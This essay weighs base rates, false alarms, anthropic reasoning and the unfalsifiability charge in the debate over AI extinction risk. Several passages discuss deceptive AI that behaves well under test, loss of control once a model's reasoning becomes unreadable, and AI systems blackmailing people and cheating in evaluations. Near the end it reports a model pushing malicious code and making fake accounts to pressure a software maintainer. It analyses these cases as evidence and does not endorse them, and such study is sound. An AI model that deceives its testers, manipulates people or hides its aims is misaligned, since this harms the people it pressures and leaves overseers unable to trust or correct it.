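The sceptics' argument also assumes that past warnings were wrong. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of a 2013 European Environment Agency report, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases in which critics said that regulators had acted against a minor or nonexistent danger. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if a government had taken regulatory action and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the suspected risk was absent.

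Four cases qualified. American regulators had required warning labels on saccharin, held back food irradiation, encouraged farmers to plant extra corn against a blight, and tried to vaccinate the whole country against swine flu. Another 28 were real risks, including acid rain and damage to the ozone layer, and 32 were still undecided. In 11 cases no government had acted. In the last 13, critics had looked at only part of the danger, or the dispute was really about one risk replacing another.

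The study is good evidence that people often cry "false alarm" too soon, but poor evidence of how often alarms are false. Its cases came from people complaining about overreaction, mostly from four publications, so they are not a fair sample of alarms in general. Its definition of a false alarm also excludes scares that governments ignored, such as the supposed link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism, which large studies have failed to find. If all 11 of the ignored alarms were false, the count would be 28 real risks to 15 false alarms. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently. For instance, they list the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, though the US Food and Drug Administration regards it as generally safe. The cases also concern health and the environment, where a false alarm need not involve a prediction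 of human extinction.

The swine flu case shows why a false alarm can be reasonable. In January 1976 a new strain of flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one. The strain resembled the flu of 1918, which had killed 40 to 50 million people, and scientists believed that every new strain so far had caused a major epidemic. President Ford decided to vaccinate everybody. About 40 million people got the vaccine before officials stopped the programme over reports of a rare nerve disease among them, and the epidemic never came. Hansen and Tickner do not think the decision was obviously wrong given what people knew. Nine out of ten warnings issued at 10% confidence should turn out to be false alarms, so a critic needs to know how confident people were as well as how often they were wrong.

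An essay posted to LessWrong in October 2025 went further and argued that the doomers had been right. Most of its examples were warnings about how people would live. It held that people of the past would find modern life impoverished in many of the ways they had feared, since we no longer recite poetry as they did, sing together for entertainment or let children roam alone.

A commenter replied with three failed predictions: the Rapture that some Christians had expected the month before, the claim that *Dungeons & Dragons* would lead to satanism, and the claim that gay marriage would lead to legal bestiality. The commenter said that picking examples on either side is a very poor way to find out whether a particular warning is right, and that anyone who denies that people overestimate new threats needs to collect unbiased data. Another commenter defended the essay as an answer to the idea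 that doomers have *always* been wrong. One counterexample refutes "always", and it can also raise the estimated chance that the next warning is true. By Laplace's rule, adding one true warning to 20 false ones nearly doubles that chance, from 4.5% to 8.7%. But the essay's examples concern lost customs and changed values, so they are weak evidence about warnings of extinction.

Some sceptical lists of failed forecasts are also selective. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* looks at Yudkowsky's own past forecasts about technology. Its author used the examples that came to mind first, suspected that a longer search would find more flattering ones, and described the selection as cherry-picked.

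Even in an unbiased list, warnings that people acted on would be hard to classify. Before the year 2000, many computers stored years as two digits, and engineers warned that systems would fail when 1999 ended. They could test this by setting a machine's clock to the last second of 1999 and waiting. Programmers fixed a great deal of software, and little went wrong. Commenters on the essay disagreed about whether this was a false alarm. One had heard that countries that did little to prepare also had little trouble. Others answered that those countries might have had few computers or used software that programmers elsewhere had already fixed. A list of warnings also leaves out disasters that nobody predicted, such as the smallpox epidemics that followed Europeans to the Americas.

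### Which cases to count

The result depends heavily on the reference class, the set of past cases a listener compares AI with. A sceptic might count every important invention, none of which has ended humanity. A listener who counts only warnings of doom has far fewer cases. The table shows the result of applying Laplace's rule to several counts. The figure of 10,000 inventions is a round number for illustration.

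| What the listener counts | Cases, all harmless or false | Starting estimate | After evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important inventions | 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Doomsday warnings, long list | 98 | 1% | 17% |
| Doomsday warnings, short list | 20 | 4.5% | 49% |
| Separate dangers on Mueller's list | 5 | 14% | 77% |

Two people who agree completely about the new evidence could therefore end up at 0.2% and 77%. There are also other ways to divide the cases. One commenter on Yudkowsky's dialogue agreed that prophets of doom have a poor record, but noted that most of them were religious. He thought people who warned about technology had done better, and gave the Luddites as an example, since industrial machinery did cause the kind of upheaval they feared.

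People who warn about AI risk often prefer a different comparison, the arrival of a more capable species among less capable ones. As modern humans spread across the world, other human species and many of the largest animals disappeared. There are few such cases, and they differ from AI because Neanderthals did not design modern humans, whereas engineers choose how to train an AI system and can test it before release. Still, the comparison can matter even to someone who doesn't find it very convincing. Suppose someone gives 90% of the weight to a record that implies a 1% risk and 10% to the species comparison, which they take to imply a 50% risk. Their overall estimate is 5.9%, of which 5 percentage points come from the species comparison.

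Yudkowsky proposes two conditions for relying on a base rate alone. There should be only one defensible reference class, and the new case should resemble the old ones as closely as they resemble each other. An estimate of when you will finish your holiday shopping meets both conditions, because this year's shopping differs from last year's no more than last year's did from the year before. AI fails at least the first condition, so neither the base rate for inventions nor the one for extinct species can settle the question by itself.

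But if these conditions are applied too strictly, they would exclude a base rate for almost anything new, since someone can always find a difference between a new case and the old ones. Yudkowsky mocks this himself. When a listener in the dialogue compares AI with the fraudster, the spokesman shouts that the two can't be compared because the man is made of carbon, not silicon. A risk advocate who rejects a comparison with past warnings has to name a difference that would change the outcome, and so does a sceptic who rejects the comparison with species.

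### Warnings nobody survives to confirm

A record of failed extinction warnings is particularly hard to interpret because nobody would be here to count one that had come true. Anyone alive to check the record could truthfully say that every prediction of human extinction has failed, whether the danger had been slight or humanity had been extremely lucky.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) raised a similar problem for natural disasters. Scientists estimate the risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars partly from how often such things have happened. But observers can't find a disaster in their own past that would have prevented them from existing. Because no one could observe this part of possible history, the "shadow" of the title, the paper concluded that such estimates systematically understate how often the worst disasters happen.

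Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the fact that only survivors can look back does not bias estimates from the historical record. A made-up case helps show why survival can still count as evidence. In it, civilisation survives in 90 of 100 low-danger worlds but in only 10 of 100 high-danger ones. All the survivors look back on a past without extinction, but 90 of these 100 survivors are in low-danger worlds. A survivor who began by thinking the two kinds of world equally likely should therefore now be 90% confident of living in a low-danger one. Philosophers disagree about how to reason from one's own existence in harder cases, such as those that depend on how many people will live in the future, but this example doesn't require settling that.

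Sceptics can therefore cite humanity's survival as evidence about dangers it has already faced. Surviving eighty years alongside nuclear weapons is evidence about the risk from those weapons, but much weaker evidence about the risk from superintelligence, which nobody has yet lived alongside. Sceptics can also avoid most of the difficulty by looking at warnings of lesser catastrophes. Many people in the twentieth century predicted a war that would kill half of humanity. No such war happened, and if one had, it would have left plenty of people to record that it had been predicted.

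## The charge turned against those who warn about AI

Some sceptics answer that risk advocates are the ones with a reply to everything, which would make the case for AI risk self-sealing, meaning that no observation could count against it. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), by three founders of the AI company Mechanize, makes this charge at length in response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. The book argues that AI systems trained by anything like today's methods will end up with preferences very different from ours, and that once powerful enough, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

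Barnett and colleagues agree that it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof. But they argue that the theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it predicts nothing about the weaker systems that come first. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee how easily today's models could be made to behave in a friendly way, and then said their theories had always been compatible with this.

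The essay itself shows that some of the book's case can be challenged. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI with evolution, which selected humans for spreading their genes but produced creatures who like ice cream. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can change only the genome, which holds none of what an animal learns in its lifetime, whereas gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts every connection in the network. They think training is more like raising a child, which often instils the values the parents intended. A commenter objected that engineers steer all those connections with a simple scoring rule that would easily fit into DNA, so in practice their control is not very fine. This is a disagreement about how training works, which research can help to settle.

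### "AI is different"

Another sceptic, writing on a forum for effective altruists in 2026, traced the problem to the premise that AI is different in kind from anything before it. With that premise, a risk advocate can dismiss a base rate by saying that superintelligence belongs to no past sample. If a sceptic names an obstacle, such as the time it takes to build factories, the advocate can reply that enough intelligence will remove it. If the sceptic offers a comparison, the advocate can always find a difference, because the future machine is so loosely described. The writer thought this was how people with the same facts could reach risk estimates of 1% and 50%.

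These moves are faults only when nobody gives a reason for them. One commenter thought that the fact that electricity and television did not automate all intellectual work was weak evidence that AI won't, because it is much clearer how AI could. The same commenter thought earlier technologies were a good guide to how AI will spread through the economy. Someone who relies on history for one question but not another, and gives a reason each time, is not avoiding every comparison.

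The critic also argued that prediction should be harder than explanation. People still disagree about what ended slavery, despite full archives, so the critic expected armchair reasoning about an unprecedented machine to be even less reliable. That goes too far, since an insurer can predict roughly how many customers will die next year without being able to explain each death. The insurer has long records and nobody has any for superintelligence, but that is as much a problem for confident optimists.

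### "A superintelligence would find a way round it"

Yudkowsky and Soares write that a superintelligence must never try to kill us "because it would succeed". This is partly a matter of definition. If "superintelligence" means a machine able to defeat every human defence, then citing a lock or an off switch can't count as an objection. But the definition doesn't show that anyone will build such a machine, or that it will arrive before people have learned to control weaker ones.

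Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period in which AI systems are like Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which could not take over the world. During that period, engineers can find and correct faults, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI to dragons and answer that it hardly matters how slowly dragons grow up if they roast you when they are mature. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slower growth would make them safer.

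S.K. gives a better answer in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a point-by-point reply on LessWrong. S.K. describes a fictional company that improves its AI step by step and still loses control, because one of the intermediate models no longer reasons in words that researchers can read, so nobody notices that its aims have changed. This account depends on a condition that people can check as AI develops, whereas anyone could say "It would think of something" about any safeguard, even one that works perfectly. To make that reply specific, a risk advocate has to name the safeguard and explain how a machine would defeat it. For example, researchers can test the claim "It would persuade the guard" on guards.

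### "Good behaviour is what a deceptive AI would show"

One participant in the discussion of *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a LessWrong post, did not expect an unaligned superintelligence (one that does not reliably pursue what people want it to) to hurt a company's revenues by behaving badly before its takeover had succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares make the milder claim that when a current chatbot insists it is friendly, this is "just not very much evidence", because its makers trained it repeatedly until it said so.

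Barnett and colleagues reply that anyone could say the same about a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The coworker might be plotting to poison everybody, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007) supplies a way to judge this exchange, and it constrains Yudkowsky's own side as well. The essay begins with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and described the reasoning of their accusers in 1631. If a woman had led a bad life, she was guilty. If she had led a good one, that proved her guilt too, because witches try to appear virtuous. Probability theory forbids this. For any claim H and any possible observation E,

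P(H) = P(H, if E) × P(E) + P(H, if not E) × P(not E)

The probability someone assigns to a claim before a test must equal the average of the probabilities they would assign after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. If one of two possible results would raise the probability, the other must lower it.

Suppose a listener thinks it 50% likely that a model is deceptive, and that aligned models behave badly in 5% of tests and deceptive ones in 10%. Bad behaviour is then twice as likely from a deceptive model, so seeing it raises the listener's estimate to 67%. Good behaviour is almost as likely from a deceptive model (90%) as from an aligned one (95%), so seeing it lowers the estimate only to about 49%. The listener would expect bad behaviour in 7.5% of tests and good behaviour in 92.5%, and the average of the two estimates, weighted by those frequencies, is exactly the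 original 50%.

Good behaviour is therefore weak evidence, but it can't be worthless if bad behaviour counts. Ignoring it completely requires assuming that deceptive models misbehave in tests exactly as often as aligned ones, in which case misbehaviour would not be evidence either. Yudkowsky and Soares cite bad behaviour, including cases of AI systems blackmailing people in tests, cheating at programming and driving users to delusion. Citing these cases is consistent with calling good behaviour "not very much evidence", but not with calling it "no evidence".

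Risk advocates can make a more careful version of the claim by adding a third possibility, that the model is openly faulty. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being aligned, a 25% chance of being openly faulty and a 25% chance of being deceptive. Aligned and deceptive models each behave well in 95% of tests, and faulty ones in half. After one good result, the chance of deception rises from 25% to 28%, because the model is now less likely to be openly faulty. Good behaviour can therefore be evidence of deception. But the chance that something is wrong with the model falls from 50% to 43%, so the listener should still be less worried.

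Weak evidence can also add up. In the simpler example, twenty independent tests with good results would cut the chance of deception from 50% to 25%. Barnett and colleagues point to millions of conversations every day in which AI systems rarely, if ever, plot against anyone. S.K. replies that no known model could survive without people or take over, so a model with either goal would gain nothing by trying. If that is right, those conversations are not independent tests, because a deceptive model would have the same reason to behave well in all of them. Later conversations would then add almost no evidence beyond the first.

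The comparison with cookies works as an argument against suspecting an AI for no reason, but it leaves out the reason Yudkowsky and Soares gave. Nobody trained the coworker to bring cookies by correcting every other response. We also know from long experience that coworkers very rarely poison one another. A closer comparison would be a court-ordered apology, which is weak evidence of remorse.

### "You are paid not to believe it"

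This reply is easy to make against Mechanize's founders, because if their critics are right, their company is doing harm. LessWrong users discussed whether the founders held their views because of the company. One had the impression that they had held similar views well before they started it. Another found a comment that Barnett had written two years earlier, which made much the same forecast but took a different attitude to what people should do about it. The accusation is specific enough to check, because anyone can compare what the founders wrote before and after they started the company.

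Others suggest that sceptics are motivated by fear. A reader of Scott Alexander's essay on false alarms proposed that the idea of AI doom is so frightening that people reach for any argument against it. But someone who calls sceptics greedy if they have a stake in AI and scared if they don't can explain away every sceptic. Telling risk advocates that they want money or importance has the same fault. Accusing sceptics of greed or fear also doesn't address Barnett and colleagues' arguments about the book.

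### Predicting the end without the path

People who warn about AI risk often say that a theory can predict an outcome without predicting the steps. For example, a beginner playing the strongest chess program can be sure of losing without foreseeing a single move. This is true, but the beginner's confidence comes from the program's record against other people. A superintelligence has no such record, so confidence that it would try to win, and would succeed, needs a different basis.

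Barnett had already complained on LessWrong that prominent risk advocates rarely predict anything new about what will happen before the catastrophe. In reply, a risk advocate imagined a dog in a burning room. People who warn that the fire will grow disagree with those who expect it to go out, but until the end they predict the same things as someone who thinks the fire will grow and somehow spare the dog. In the same way, the advocate argued, risk advocates made different predictions from people who thought human-level AI was impossible in our lifetimes, but not from those who expect powerful AI agents and no disaster. The advocate concluded that if two views predict the same observations until the end, neither is more falsifiable than the other.

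A critic answered that some theories rule out less than others. "The sky is green" and "the sky is not green" can each be wrong, but "the sky could be green or not" can't. This is a fair objection to anyone who would accept any result as compatible with doom, but the advocate is right that "it will probably be fine" rules nothing out either. Where the two sides expect the same observations, they disagree about the prior probability of disaster, which depends heavily on the choice of reference class.

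A successful prediction is also evidence only against people who expected something else. A commenter on Barnett and colleagues' essay objected to giving Yudkowsky credit for foreseeing the faults of modern AI, because researchers had noticed similar ones long before. In a 1998 experiment, for example, a simulated cyclist earned rewards for riding towards a goal and lost nothing for riding away from it, so it rode in circles.

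### Forecasts with dates

Some risk advocates have made predictions that can fail. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presented a scenario for the next few years of AI progress, with many numerical predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the predictions for 2025 with what happened. The scenario predicted that the best score on a software engineering test would reach 85% by the middle of that year, but the best model scored 74.5%. It also predicted that OpenAI's annual revenue would reach $18 billion, and the actual rate was slightly higher, at about $20 billion. Overall, progress on the measurable predictions ran at about 65% of the forecast pace, a figure that Lifland and Kokotajlo raised to about 75% in July 2026.

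This group has moved its dates in both directions. Slow progress in 2025 implied later dates. Then the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines.

November's change was much larger. METR, an independent evaluator, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of help from AI. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding progress up 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been under 4% even in their most aggressive model. They said the model had been wrong and looked for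 reasons. They now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, and they give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

People who revise their estimates after both slow and fast years are not treating every observation as evidence for their view. But their forecasts mostly test their beliefs about how quickly AI will improve. If automated researchers arrive in 2027 and stay under human control, they will have been right about the speed and wrong about much of the danger.

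Forecasts of the danger itself are rarer. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes one by Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher. In November 2026, Shlegeris put the chance that misaligned AI would end normal life within a year at maybe 20%, whether through death, enslavement or the damage from related disasters. One year without such an outcome would be only weak evidence against this estimate. But if the risk were 20% every year, the chance of five such years in a row would be only 33%, so a long run of them would be stronger evidence.

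### What would change their minds

*AI 2027* names a development that would be a reason for more hope. If the first AI systems to automate AI research still reason in mostly faithful English, it says, people will find it much easier to notice when the systems' aims go wrong. S.K. would need to see that developers can align a superintelligence by testing weaker systems first, or that such a machine is impossible. But Yudkowsky and Soares call a mature AI's preferences "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained", so a good result from a new training method would hardly reassure them.

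Barnett and colleagues ask for testable predictions about present-day systems and for specific evidence of hostile intent. Yet they describe all the bad behaviour listed in the book as human rather than alien, even when the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", since Hitler was a person. AI systems learn from human writing, so a sceptic could say this about almost anything they do. S.K. offers a possible exception, a version of ChatGPT that developed a persona obsessed with spirals and had users post its messages on Reddit. Another commenter thought the distinction between human and alien behaviour mattered little, because a superintelligent human with selfish aims would be dangerous too.

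Bets are another way to commit in advance. Under the same essay, a sceptic offered to bet up to $10,000 against AI advancing quickly. The sceptic put the chance of a single agent dominating everyone else within ten years below 0.001%. A risk advocate pointed out that money would be worthless to the winner if everybody were dead or extremely rich. To get round this, they discussed having the sceptic pay $1,000 immediately and get back $2,000, adjusted for the growth of global stocks, if the world was still fairly normal at the end of 2034. The advocate was interested but put off a decision.

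Both sides now have a real incident to interpret. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reported that during its security tests Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 sent malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, though no harm resulted. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that in replications the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. They advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence anyway.

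Newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the models were better trained or had detected that they were being tested. If better training was the cause, the improvement supports Barnett and colleagues' view that developers can fix AI one version at a time. If the models detected the test, their good behaviour is much weaker evidence of how they would act outside one.
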